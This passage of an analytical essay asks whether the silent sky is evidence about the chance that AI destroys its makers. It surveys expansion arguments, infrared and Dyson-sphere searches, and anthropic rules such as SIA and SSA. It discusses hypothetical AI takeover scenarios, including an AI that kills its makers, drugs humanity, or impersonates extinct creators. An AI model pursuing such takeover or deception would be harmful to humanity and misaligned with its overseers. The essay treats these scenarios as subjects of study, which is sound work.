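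There is a serious possibility that M is far below one. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord have argued that we know so little about the biological factors in the Drake equation that we may well be alone, or nearly so, in the observable universe.

The same uncertainty affects people who find the silence reassuring. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* uses the Great Filter to question predictions of doom, but only "provided we are not the only ones like us". If we are the only ones, nobody else could have built an AI, so the absence of alien AIs should not lower anyone's estimate of the danger to humanity.

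### AIs that stay at home

The value of *a* depends on what a superintelligence does once its makers are dead. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that a superintelligence might stay where it is. Natural selection gave living things a drive to compete and spread, but engineers design machines, so machines need not be aggressive or expansionist.

Craig Walton, an Earth scientist, disputes this in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. He points out that anything that copies itself evolves by natural selection if the copies vary and some varieties copy themselves more successfully than others. An AI spreading through the galaxy would meet these conditions. Its parts would need to adapt to local materials and energy sources, and they could not keep one another up to date because messages between distant stars take thousands of years. Some parts would therefore come to differ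 from the rest, and the ones that spread fastest would become the most common.

This is a good reason to think that an AI that has begun to spread will continue, but it doesn't show that an AI will start spreading in the first place. Walton accepts that an AI could avoid evolving by never expanding, but he thinks it unlikely that one aggressive enough to wipe out its makers would never expand.

A single goal could lead a machine both to kill its makers and to stay near its home star. If it wanted only to keep some local process running, it might kill its makers because they could switch it off, and it might have little use for other stars. A commenter on Lewis's post imagined an AI instructed to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It drugs everyone, finds a way to blow up the Sun, and shuts itself down with its task complete.

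Another commenter replied that a machine trying to maximise its chance of success would also send out probes that took few resources, in case the bomb failed or aliens repaired the Sun. Such a machine can have a reason to control the galaxy even if its goal is modest, but one that was satisfied with being 99% sure would not send the probes. Grace and Yudkowsky similarly disagree about whether useful machines would pursue their goals without limit.

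That disagreement matters for f as well as a. An AI that wants unlimited resources has more reason both to kill its makers and to leave its planet, so f and a are probably both high if most AIs are like that, and both lower if most have limited goals. AI could kill nine species in ten and still rarely spread afterwards, but only if most AIs had goals that led them to kill their makers but not to expand beyond their planet.

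Misuse could produce that combination. If an obedient AI wiped out its makers on a dictator's orders, it might have no further orders and nobody left to give it new ones.

### AIs that destroy themselves

A superintelligence might also destroy itself. Walton finds it contrived to suppose that an AI eliminates its makers and later dies before it can colonise the galaxy. He thinks a disaster that kills both at once would be more believable. He prefers the simpler explanation that humanity is the first species in the galaxy to get this far. If so, he writes, we might be AI's first and perhaps only victims, because our AI could colonise the galaxy before anyone else evolved.

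A reader of his post offered what the reader called pure speculation about how the machine could outlive its makers and still fail. Perhaps most civilisations build their first powerful AI by training it on their own writings, as we did. Such an AI could become capable enough to destroy them while still making occasional confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations, which are common in space.

If there are many civilisations, an explanation of this kind has to hold for nearly all of them. If each AI that kills its makers has a 90% chance of destroying itself before it spreads, the chance that none spreads is 59% with five such AIs and about 0.5% with 50. So these explanations are plausible only in a galaxy with few technological civilisations, where the silence would need little explanation anyway.

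### Survivors that do not spread

The silence might also have a cause unrelated to AI. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that civilisations die out because they stop having enough children. Women worldwide had on average 5.3 children in 1963 and 2.2 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan projects that the average will settle at about 1.35, which would leave fewer than 10,000 people alive soon after the year 3000. He thinks any intelligent species that develops medicine, contraception and comfortable lives could die out the same way.

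Machines could keep operating after their makers die out, so Dougan has to explain why we don't see them. He argues that machines never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop working when nobody is left to need them. He also treats the empty sky as evidence that machines can't become conscious, because he thinks conscious machines would be colonising space.

That inference is weak, because a probe doesn't need consciousness to mine an asteroid and build a copy of itself. Bacteria spread very effectively with no sign of consciousness. The forecast is also fragile, since it extends a sixty-year trend over a thousand years. Any group that kept having more children, and passed the habit on, would make up a growing share of the population. But if Dougan were right, civilisations could build superintelligence, be unharmed by it and still disappear without a trace. That would lower b in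 the formula and leave f unchanged.

In May 2026, according to Ivliev, the astronomer Sergei Popov published another explanation of how AI could keep civilisations at home without harming them. Popov suggests that as a civilisation grows too complicated for its members to manage, they leave more of their large decisions to AI. If they wanted to colonise the galaxy mainly for prestige and romance, a rational AI adviser would talk them out of it.

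Popov's suggestion would make a silent galaxy compatible with a low f. If survivors spread only 10% of the time, and so do the AIs of extinct civilisations, the chance of silence with five builders nearby is 61% whatever the value of f. Someone who accepts Popov's suggestion therefore can't also treat the silence as a sign that AI drives civilisations extinct.

### Quiet expansion

Ivliev replies that a rational AI would have a better reason to send out probes. A civilisation in one place can lose everything in one catastrophe, and a few archives around other stars would protect against that at little cost. He argues that the probes are worth sending if pV > c, where p is the chance of such a catastrophe, V is the value the civilisation places on surviving or preserving its knowledge, and c is the cost of the probes.

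He estimates that sending probes to other stars would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar panels in space would collect in less than half a day if none were lost. About ten thousand star systems lie within a hundred light years of us. A civilisation could send a probe to each by launching one a year for ten thousand years. If the probes built a few more at each stop, they could cross the galaxy in roughly ten million years, about a thousandth of its age.

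These figures assume a civilisation whose machines can repair themselves, mine and manufacture in space without help from their home planet. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that stage. He argues that once civilisations reach it, a universal refusal to expand is hard to believe, because they need not share values and one exception would be enough.

He also expects most of this expansion to be hard to see. Small probes that stay dormant for long periods, use little power and avoid living planets would give off almost no waste heat. Both survivors and the AIs of dead civilisations could send such probes, which would lower a and b, the chances of *visible* expansion. If the values in the table's first row fell from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.01 and 0.09, silence would favour an f of 90% by about 1.4 to 1 instead of 24 to 1.

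Ivliev nevertheless thinks that no old civilisation capable of this ever arose within reach of us, because otherwise we would expect to find its probes or their remains in the solar system. He acknowledges that a small dead machine would be very hard to find and that few people have looked. The absence of known artefacts is therefore weaker evidence than he sometimes suggests. It also tells us little about f, because AI doom is only one of the things that could stop a species before it built such an industry in space. Others include war, a failure of government and the difficulty of the engineering.

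Fear might also keep civilisations quiet. A commenter on Lewis's post described a game in which a hundred people sit in separate rooms and each chooses to expand or hide. One of them is the strongest, but nobody knows who. If the strongest player expands, they win a large prize and everyone else gets nothing. If they hide, everyone else who hid gets the same small prize, and anyone who expanded gets nothing.

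If all the others are hiding, a player who expands has one chance in a hundred of being the strongest. Expanding is then better only if the large prize is worth more than a hundred times the small one. A cautious player might hide even then, since most people would refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of colonising Mars and a 50% chance of human extinction. Hiding can therefore be stable once everyone does it. But if the strongest player is expanding, hiding gains the others nothing, so the game doesn't show how universal hiding would start. Other commenters objected that a civilisation using the energy of many stars can't conceal the heat, so it has to choose between growing and hiding.

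Older rivals pose the same danger to a civilisation whether or not AI has replaced its makers. Unless AIs are more or less likely to hide than their makers, hiding reduces a and b together and makes the silence less informative about f.

### Expansion close to the speed of light

An AI that expanded at almost the speed of light would be hard to see for a different reason, which commenters on Lewis's post also discussed. Its probes would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion, so we would have little time to see it coming.

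If a civilisation D light years away begins to expand at speed v, its light takes D years to reach us and its probes take D × c/v years. Ignoring the expansion of space, we could watch it coming for

D × (c/v − 1) years.

An expansion that began a billion light years away would be visible for a billion years before it arrived if it travelled at half the speed of light, for about ten million years at 99%, and for one million years at 99.9%. If it began on the far side of our own galaxy, 100,000 light years away, and travelled at 99.9% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only a century.

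The effect is large only at speeds that may be out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that reaching 99% of light speed would take antimatter, while fusion would allow 80%. At 80%, an expansion that began a billion light years away would give 250 million years of warning. Some of Lewis's readers doubted that anything solid could survive hitting dust at 99.9% of light speed. Time spent building new probes along the way would slow the advance further and make it visible for longer.

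*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that any spaceship moving at a large fraction of light speed would produce effects visible from far away, so there are probably no such ships in the part of the universe we can see. That may be right, but a brighter launch would not give us more warning, because we could not see it before its light arrived, and the probes would be only slightly behind.

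Suppose all the nearby builders are a billion light years away, and any expansion was equally likely to begin at any time in the past five billion years. Probes travelling at 99% of light speed would have arrived by now for about 80% of the possible starting dates. Another 20% are too recent for the light to have reached us. Only about 0.2% would let us see the expansion approaching today.

If we expect five builders over those five billion years, and a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, the fact that nobody is in view favours an f of 90% over an f of 10% by only 1.006 to 1. Adding the fact that nobody has arrived raises the ratio to about 13 to 1. Whether we may count that fact is disputed, because if the probes had come long ago, we would probably not be here to notice.

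## Searches for alien technology

How much we can infer from the failure to find alien technology depends on where astronomers have looked and what they could have detected there. They have looked hardest for waste heat, because any civilisation that uses energy must eventually release it as heat, whether living beings or the machines they built are in charge.

### Heat from other galaxies

If a civilisation captured most of the starlight in its galaxy, the galaxy would be dim in visible light and very bright in the mid-infrared. Griffith, Wright and colleagues looked for such galaxies in data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in infrared (*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, 2015). They limited the search to about 100,000 galaxies near enough to appear larger than a point, because more distant ones are easy to confuse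 with dusty stars. The only earlier search of this kind in a peer-reviewed journal covered 163 galaxies.

Griffith and colleagues estimated the largest share of each suspicious galaxy's starlight that could be emerging as waste heat, generously assuming that the galaxy contained only old stars and alien machinery. The share was above 50% for 50 galaxies and above 85% for none. They presume that those 50 are natural galaxies forming many stars, where dust absorbs the starlight and glows, but they had not checked each one.

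If these galaxies are typical, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than one galaxy in 33,000 has a civilisation using more than 85% of its starlight. But a civilisation using only a tenth of the starlight in a dusty spiral galaxy would probably have escaped notice. An earlier paper in the series, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), predicted that a thorough analysis could lower the limit to about 25% of a galaxy's starlight.

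The survey is therefore evidence against the existence of AIs that consume everything within reach, and equally against civilisations that survived building AI and do the same. It provides little evidence about whether the small, dormant probes that Ivliev expects exist.

### Project Hephaistos

Astronomers also look for Dyson spheres, hypothetical swarms of structures that collect a star's light. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) began with about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. The WISE infrared space telescope had detected about 320,000 of them clearly enough at the two wavelengths where a Dyson sphere should stand out. The team compared these with 220,745 models of stars with Dyson spheres that blocked at least 10% of the light and had temperatures between 100 and 700 kelvin.

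About 11,000 stars fitted a model well. The team then excluded stars in dusty nebulae, stars with weak signals and images in which several objects had blurred together. Seven candidates remained, labelled A to G, all small, cool stars called M dwarfs.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined the seven stars and three similar ones, H to J. All had ordinary masses and sizes. Those with spectra showed no sign of being young, which counts against the usual natural explanation, a disc of dust left over from a star's birth.

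The most likely explanation is a dusty galaxy far behind the star. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy that glows in the infrared can make the star in front of it seem too warm. Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources near A, B and G and argued that such galaxies are common enough to account for all seven candidates (*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, 2024). *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) used sharper radio images to confirm that the source near G is a background galaxy with an active black hole. The star itself gave off no detectable radio waves.

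Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, settled two more cases by observing D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. A Dyson sphere at the temperature the candidates seemed to have would lie within about one Earth-Sun distance of its star, so the two would look like a single point. The telescope instead showed a separate galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, the star supplied only about 2% of the light from D and 10% from E.

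*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) compared each remaining candidate star's exact position with the centre of its infrared glow and searched older images for faint neighbours. It found strong evidence of a background galaxy for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, ambiguous evidence for F, H and J, and little evidence for I.

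They had also found little evidence against D, which had the smallest offset of all, before the Webb images revealed a galaxy there. So the weak case against I is a poor reason to think it genuine. The lack of radio detections for most candidates is also weak evidence that they are genuine, because Ren and colleagues found radio detections for only 12 of 144 known galaxies of the suspected type.

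No candidate has turned out to be a Dyson sphere. Some of the 5 million stars could still have one, because WISE could not test most of them and the filters might have removed a real one. In an earlier analysis of more than 100 million stars, the project concluded that at most about one star in 100,000 could have a Dyson sphere of the kinds easiest to detect.

### Radio signals and the solar system

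Radio surveys look for transmitters instead of energy use. Breakthrough Listen, the largest such programme, reported in 2020 that it had found no alien signal from 1,327 nearby stars. It could have detected a narrow-band beam about as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, if the beam was pointing at us at the time. A promising signal recorded in 2019 from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, turned out to be interference from human technology. These searches limit how many civilisations could be transmitting towards us, but they would not detect an AI that had no interest in communicating.

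Alien probes might also have visited the Solar System. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that the Moon would be a good place for a self-copying probe to build its factories. If the probe ran nuclear reactors made from lunar materials, they would have left unusual ratios of thorium to certain isotopes of neodymium or barium. He also suggests digging for artefacts that a probe might have buried in exchange for what it took. He is less hopeful about asteroids, where traces of mining would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes.

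Ellery's paper is a proposal, so it has no sample, detection threshold or null result. Finding a reactor's remains would show that a machine had once been here, but probably not what happened to its makers.

### What Olson and Ord infer from an empty sky

In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) consider civilisations that spread from galaxy to galaxy. They want to know q, the share of civilisations at humanity's stage that go on to spread this way, and v, the fastest practical speed of spreading as a fraction of the speed of light.

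In their model, civilisations at our stage appear at random places, at a rate that follows the formation of Earth-like planets after a delay of several billion years for evolution. Let r set the scale of that rate. Those that spread settle every galaxy they reach, so each occupies a sphere that grows at speed v until it meets another. The share of space still unoccupied today is

exp(−r q v³ S),

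where S, which comes from the history of the universe, is about 1,268 when we measure distance in billions of light years and time in billions of years. The expected number of expanding civilisations whose light has reached us, but whose probes have not, is

r q (1 − v³) S.

Readers can supply their own prior beliefs about q and v. For r, which might lie anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰, Olson and Ord use a log-uniform prior, which gives every tenfold range the same probability. They also adopt the self-indication assumption (SIA), which treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers like oneself.

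Under the SIA, each combination of r, q and v gets a weight proportional to the number of civilisations like ours that would find themselves in unoccupied space today, which is r × exp(−r q v³ S). The log-uniform prior for r is proportional to 1/r, which cancels the r. Integrating the remaining exponential over all r gives 1/(q v³ S). So we should divide our prior for q by q and our prior for v by v³, then rescale each so that its probabilities add up to 1.

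Suppose someone thinks the top speed of expansion is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light. The slower speed gets 729 times the weight of the faster one, so they should become 99.9% sure of it. If they also think q, the chance that a civilisation like ours spreads, is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, they should become 90% sure of the lower figure. Their estimate of that chance would then fall from 50% to 18%. Both shifts happen because rare or slow expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours to appear.

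Now suppose a survey that should notice a share s of the visible expanding civilisations finds none. The weight becomes

1/(q [v³ + s(1 − v³)]).

With a perfect survey, s and the bracket both equal 1, so beliefs about speed return to the original prior. The person who was 99.9% sure of the slower speed goes back to 50%. Even a survey that would notice only a tenth of the visible civilisations lowers that confidence to 88%. Slow expansion had seemed likely partly because it allowed for many civilisations, and many slow civilisations should have been visible.

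The survey does not change beliefs about q at all. It is evidence about r times q, the rate at which expanding civilisations appear, and r is so uncertain that civilisations at our stage could be either common and unlikely to expand or rare and likely to. If we knew r, the survey would change beliefs about q. With values of r and v at which we would expect to see five expanding civilisations if every civilisation at our stage expanded, a perfect survey that found none would by itself favour a q of 10% over 90% by about 55 to 1.

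The pessimism about q comes from the SIA. Without it, and with the same prior for r, an unoccupied and silent sky is only about 1.01 times as probable if q is 10% as it is if q is 90%.

Olson and Ord split q into the chances of getting past separate obstacles, such as surviving and then choosing to expand. Their reweighting makes us more pessimistic about every obstacle that all civilisations face, so they conclude that it raises our estimate of humanity's extinction risk. For AI, this holds only if AI-caused extinction tends to prevent expansion. If AIs that kill their makers expand 10% of the time and surviving civilisations expand 90% of the time, expansion is 4.6 times rarer when f is 90% than when it is 10%, so the reweighting favours the higher f by 4.6 to 1. If both are equally likely to expand, the reweighting provides no evidence about f.

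If humanity began to expand between galaxies, beliefs about q would return to the original prior, but too late to help us avoid the dangers on the way. Olson and Ord's forecast about speed can be tested sooner. If they are right, Breakthrough Starshot, a project to design a probe that flies at 20% of the speed of light, should run into stubborn difficulties. If much faster craft began to look practical, that would also discredit their pessimism about survival, which rests on the same reasoning.

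They don't assign a value of s to present astronomical data. Griffith and colleagues' search of 100,000 galaxies can't determine it, because those galaxies are relatively close and most of the model's expanding civilisations would be billions of light years away.

### What a detection would show

The figures below compare an f of 90% with an f of 10% for a case in which a future search succeeds. They are rough because they depend on invented but plausible inputs.

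Waste heat from a whole galaxy would show that something had spread through it, but not whether its makers were alive. If such finds are rare, the probability of one is nearly proportional to the chance that a builder leads to expansion. With the chances of expansion used above, 90% for survivors and 10% for AIs that kill their makers, waste heat would favour the lower f by 4.6 to 1. Reversing those percentages would make it favour the higher f by the same ratio. Dust is easily mistaken for machinery, as the history of the Hephaistos candidates shows.

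**A living biological civilisation with advanced AI** would be evidence for a low f if its AI were superintelligent. If survivors are so rare that finding one is a surprise, the find favours an f of 10% over an f of 90% by almost 9 to 1. But if there were about 50 builders that we would have detected had they survived, the chance of finding at least one survivor would be over 99% even with an f of 90%. We would then learn almost nothing about f from the find until we had also counted the extinct builders.

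From a distance, a civilisation whose AI was not yet superintelligent could easily look like one that had survived superintelligence. Finding it would not be evidence of survival, because the danger would still be ahead. An AI that had killed its makers might also impersonate them.

Bailey suggested that finding **machines with no trace of their makers** would be evidence for AI as the Great Filter. It would be only weak evidence for a high f, because machines can outlast their makers without having harmed them. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) ran the Drake equation many thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. In his main case, detectable AI was the dominant intelligence in the Milky Way in 48% of runs and biological intelligence in 16%. He assumed that AI is harder to produce than biological intelligence, usually lasts longer and spreads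 faster, but not that it suppresses its makers.

Part of that result arises because he credited a run to AI whenever the galaxy held more than one artificial civilisation, however many biological ones there were. If a machine has been travelling for a million years, its makers could easily have died out for another reason, or still be alive on a distant planet. If half of the machines we might find from civilisations that survived AI showed no trace of their makers, finding a machine without such a trace would favour an f of 90% by about 1.7 to 1. If nine tenths showed no trace, the ratio would be 1.1 to 1. Machines into which their makers had willingly copied their minds would look much the same, although those makers would not count as extinct.

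**Finding a planet with relics of industry but no present activity** would barely change the estimate of f, though it would seem like a warning. In the earlier example of a thousand species, 400 died early of other causes and 200 built superintelligence. Suppose one in ten of the AIs that killed their makers then stopped working. There would be 418 dead, inactive planets if f were 90% and 402 if it were 10%, a ratio of 1.04. A planet where machines were still running but nobody was alive would be much stronger evidence that AI had killed its makers.

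We might not recognise such a planet even if we found one. The relics we could detect from far away would probably be industrial gases in its atmosphere. Ellery mentions chlorofluorocarbons, some of which last for centuries, so they could still be there if the industry had recently stopped, moved into space or become cleaner.

**A message describing its senders' history** could be much stronger evidence than the other finds if it also covered other civilisations. Suppose it listed ten civilisations that had built superintelligence, eight of which had been killed by AI. If the list were accurate and the ten were a fair sample, it would favour an f of 90% over 10% by more than 500,000 to 1.

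Doubt about the senders' honesty would remove most of that strength. If there were a 10% chance that they had made the list up, and an invented list was equally likely to give any number of deaths from none to ten, the ratio would be only about 20 to 1. A message about only the senders' own survival, like the aliens' reply in *Contact*, would be even weaker evidence.

### What light has not yet brought

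Any detection would also be out of date. We see the Hephaistos stars as they were up to about a thousand years ago, and most of the galaxies Griffith and colleagues surveyed as they were millions of years ago or more.

We may be unable to see most builders. The region from which light has reached us now has a volume of about 400,000 cubic billions of light years. If builders had appeared throughout it at a steady rate for the past five billion years, their number would be proportional to 400,000 × 5, or two million. The corresponding figure for places and times inside our past light cone is 1,268, which Olson and Ord call S. On these assumptions, fewer than one builder in a thousand would be close enough and early enough for us to have had any chance of seeing it.

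## Inferences from our own existence

Telescopes can observe only a small share of the places where anyone might have built superintelligence. Some philosophers try to learn more from the fact that we exist, at an early stage of technology and early in the history of the universe. They disagree about which rule to use when reasoning from this fact, and the choice can change the resulting estimate by a factor of a thousand or more.

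### Ten people or a thousand

In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu uses an example he credits to the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms, but you haven't yet seen its number.

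The self-indication assumption (SIA), which Olson and Ord adopted, gives tails a hundred times the weight of heads because tails means a hundred times as many people who might be you. You should then be 99% sure of tails. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the people who exist. A world gets no extra weight for containing more people, so tails stays at 50%.

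Suppose you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so it favours heads by 100 to 1. Under SSA you should now be 99% sure of heads. Under SIA the evidence exactly cancels the earlier preference for tails, so your credence in heads returns to 50%.

Both rules have uncomfortable consequences. Xu repeats Bostrom's story in which physicists are about to test two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher using SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

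SSA avoids this, but its answers depend on who belongs in the reference class. If rooms 11 to 1,000 held chimpanzees, you would have to decide whether you could have been a chimpanzee. If so, your low room number is strong evidence for heads. Otherwise, it is no evidence.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and, later, Leslie applied the reasoning behind SSA to the human future. Roughly 120 billion people have been born so far. Suppose humanity will either die out soon, after 200 billion births, or last long enough for 200 trillion. A randomly chosen human is a thousand times as likely to be among the first 200 billion if humanity dies out soon. Someone who initially gave early extinction a 5% chance should therefore raise that to about 98%.

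Under SIA the argument fails for the same reason as in the rooms. The long future contains a thousand times as many people, so it starts with a thousand times the weight, and learning that we were born early only cancels that extra weight.

The original argument considers humanity alone. Suppose instead that there are many civilisations, each with 200 billion members if AI kills it and 200 trillion if it survives. If f is 90%, about 1% of all these individuals are among the first 200 billion of their species. If f is 10%, only about 0.11% are. Under SSA, being among them favours the higher f by about 9 to 1. Once we know f, though, our birth rank is no further evidence about humanity's fate, because doomed and surviving civilisations have the same number of early members. For a typical builder, p would then equal f.

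The 9 to 1 ratio under SSA also depends on leaving AIs out of the reference class. If an AI that killed its makers went on to run 200 trillion conscious minds, and we included them in the class, a doomed civilisation would have about as many later observers as a surviving one. Our early rank would then favour neither value of f.

### Why SIA puts the filter ahead

SIA counters the doomsday argument, but Katja Grace (2010) found in *SIA doomsday* that combining SIA with the Great Filter leads to another doomsday argument. For example, two universes might each have a trillion suitable planets and a single civilisation that spreads through space. Ten planets reach our stage in the first universe, and ten billion do in the second. The sky is about equally empty in both, but the second has a billion times as many civilisations like ours. SIA therefore favours the second by a billion to one, and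 in that universe our own chance of spreading is one in ten billion.

The effect is strong enough to outweigh most prior opinions. In a passage that Xu quotes, Grace considers someone who gives a one in a billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects at most one factor of ten ahead. She writes that after applying SIA, even this person would be "fairly confident in the large future filter". Suppose the filter totals 22 factors of ten, as in the example from Wilman and colleagues. If half lies ahead, 11 factors lie behind us instead of at least 21, so at least ten billion times as many planets reach our stage. Multiplying that by the prior odds of one in a billion gives odds of at least 10 to 1 in favour of the large future filter.

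Xu gives a version with less extreme assumptions about where the filter lies. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, multiplied by the chance that such a civilisation spreads, is one in ten billion. Suppose also that we have no idea how small each chance is, so we give equal probability to every tenfold range of the first. Under SIA, there is then a 90% probability that at least one star in ten produces a civilisation like ours and fewer than one such civilisation in a billion spreads. Xu notes that we would probably have noticed such close neighbours. SIA therefore favours universes with more civilisations only up to the point where it would be very surprising not to have seen any others.

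*SIA won't doom you*, posted on LessWrong soon afterwards, objects that the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the universe is, and the size of the filter we infer from an empty sky depends on that age. An observer who appeared soon after the first stars would see an empty sky even if life spread easily, because it would not have had time to spread. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the argument, but knowing the date only limits the count to civilisations that reach our stage at about the same time as we do, and there are more of those too if the filter is late. Another LessWrong post, *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, began as an objection and now opens with a note accepting the argument.

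Grace later tested three rules in a thesis. According to its abstract, reproduced in syntheticzero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), at most one of the three can be right, but all of them imply that human extinction is a greater risk than people otherwise think. Two do so reliably, while SSA gives different results for some parameters. Under the third rule, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace* calls full non-indexical conditioning, you use everything you remember as evidence. Someone with exactly your memories is more likely to exist if there are more people, so the rule usually behaves like SIA. Xu points out that the rule undermines itself, because it works only if nobody has an exact duplicate but favours universes so large that duplicates are almost certain.

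### Why expanding AI is different

Grace's *SIA says AI is no big threat*, also from 2010, argues that this late filter could not consist of superintelligence that kills its makers and takes over the galaxy. As Hanson and Lewis also argued, if such AIs were common, there could not be many civilisations at our stage, because the AIs would already have taken over their planets. SIA therefore counts against a future in which AI takes over everything within reach, and in favour of filters that leave space uncolonised, such as war, disease or an inability to travel far.

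This argument lowers p without changing f. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 90% or 1% of civilisations at our stage go on to build superintelligence, and is sure that superintelligence always spreads, whether or not it kills its makers. Olson and Ord's version of SIA divides the weight of each possibility by the share of civilisations that spread, so the 1% possibility becomes 90 times as likely as the 90% one. If f is 50% and humanity is typical, p falls from about 23% to about 1%. This is entirely because we conclude that we will probably never build superintelligence, as half of the few civilisations that do build it still die.

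However, if AIs that kill their makers usually do not expand through space, SIA favours a high f, as Olson and Ord's reweighting showed. SIA can therefore make AI look safer or more dangerous, depending on what one expects AI to do after a takeover.

### An exchange on LessWrong

The post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* mostly questions whether an AI could rapidly make itself much more intelligent. It also suggests, much as Lewis did, that the empty sky makes unfriendly AI less likely to be the greatest danger we face. Readers worked through a numerical example, and one commenter thought the post's suggestion followed from the Great Filter alone, without SIA or any similar rule.

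Another replied that without the self-indication assumption (SIA) the argument works "only very weakly", and assigned probabilities to four possibilities: intelligence is common and visible (20%), common but invisible (5%), common but prone to self-destruction (5%), or rare (70%). Intelligence might be common but invisible because self-copying probes force every civilisation to hide, or because interstellar dust destroys even slow ships.

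The empty sky rules out the first possibility. The other three had a combined probability of 80%, so dividing each by 0.8 gives 6.25%, 6.25% and 87.5%. This makes self-destruction only a quarter more likely than before. The commenter added that for disasters to explain the silence, something like 99.9999% of civilisations would have to destroy themselves, however much they differed in biology, geography and history.

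SIA then removes the fourth possibility, because there are far fewer observers like us if intelligence is rare. The two remaining possibilities get 50% each. The last column of the table applies SSA to the same figures, assuming that only one observer in a thousand lives at a stage like ours if civilisations survive, and that all of them do if civilisations destroy themselves.

| Possibility | Prior | After seeing an empty sky | After applying SIA | After applying SSA to all observers |
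|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Common and self-destroying | 5% | 6.25% | 50% | 98.5% |
| Rare | 70% | 87.5% | about 0% | 1.4% |

If SSA's reference class contains only observers at our stage, the last column matches the middle one. So the probability that civilisations usually destroy themselves can be 6.25%, 50% or 98.5% on the same priors and astronomy.

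The 50% also depends on the commenter's priors. SIA doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of invisible and self-destroying civilisations, because both leave plenty of observers like us. Had the priors been 5% and 1%, the result would have been 83% and 17%. Neither possibility corresponds to a particular f, since the invisible aliens might be AIs that killed their makers, and the self-destroying civilisations might have died in wars before they built any AI.

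The first commenter accepted most of this but thought AI needed separate treatment, and offered a comparison. Suppose someone feared that civilisations usually die in a physics experiment that destroys space itself, in a bubble that grows at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. We could dismiss the fear by looking at nearby stars, where the bubbles' effects would be visible. A bubble that started a thousand light years away would be in view for about ten million years before it reached us. A nuclear war or a plague would leave nothing to see at that distance. The comparison works well for an AI that expands slowly, but is much weaker for one that travels at nearly the speed of light.

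### Simulated observers

SIA would also make us confident that we live in a computer simulation, a complication that the commenter who supplied the priors set aside. Xu, who based his post on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, develops this into an objection to Grace's argument.

According to Bostrom's simulation argument, at least one of three things is true: species like ours almost always die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, those that could run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly in one. The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly favours the third, because simulations could contain vastly more people with experiences like ours than natural planets could.

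Xu supposes that a civilisation spread across many galaxies would simulate people in our apparent situation. Per galaxy, there would be a trillion times as many of them as there would be natural people in our situation in Grace's universe, where primitive civilisations are common and never spread. SIA then favours a universe of expansion and simulation over Grace's by a trillion to one. Even someone who thought there was only a one in a million chance that simulated people could be conscious should still favour simulation by a million to one.

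This removes SIA's support for a late filter. The number of simulated observers is highest when civilisations that run simulations control nearly all of space. That requires only about one expanding civilisation in each reachable region, so it makes little difference whether one civilisation in ten expands or one in a billion. Xu concludes that SIA provides no strong evidence for or against late filters in the world outside the simulation.

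The objection could still affect estimates of f if AIs and surviving makers run different numbers of simulations. Suppose both are equally likely to spread, but survivors run ten times as many simulations because they are curious about their own past. An f of 10% then produces about 4.8 times as many simulated observers as an f of 90%, and SIA favours it by that ratio. If AIs run more, perhaps to predict how rivals on other planets will behave, SIA favours the higher f instead. Nobody has any evidence about which group would run more.

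Xu doesn't endorse SIA. He and Shulman prefer something closer to Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which asks what an observer should do rather than what probability to give each world. They argue that someone who finds it absurd to infer from our existence that we are simulated can reject SIA, but should then also stop using it to predict a filter ahead.

### The grabby-aliens model

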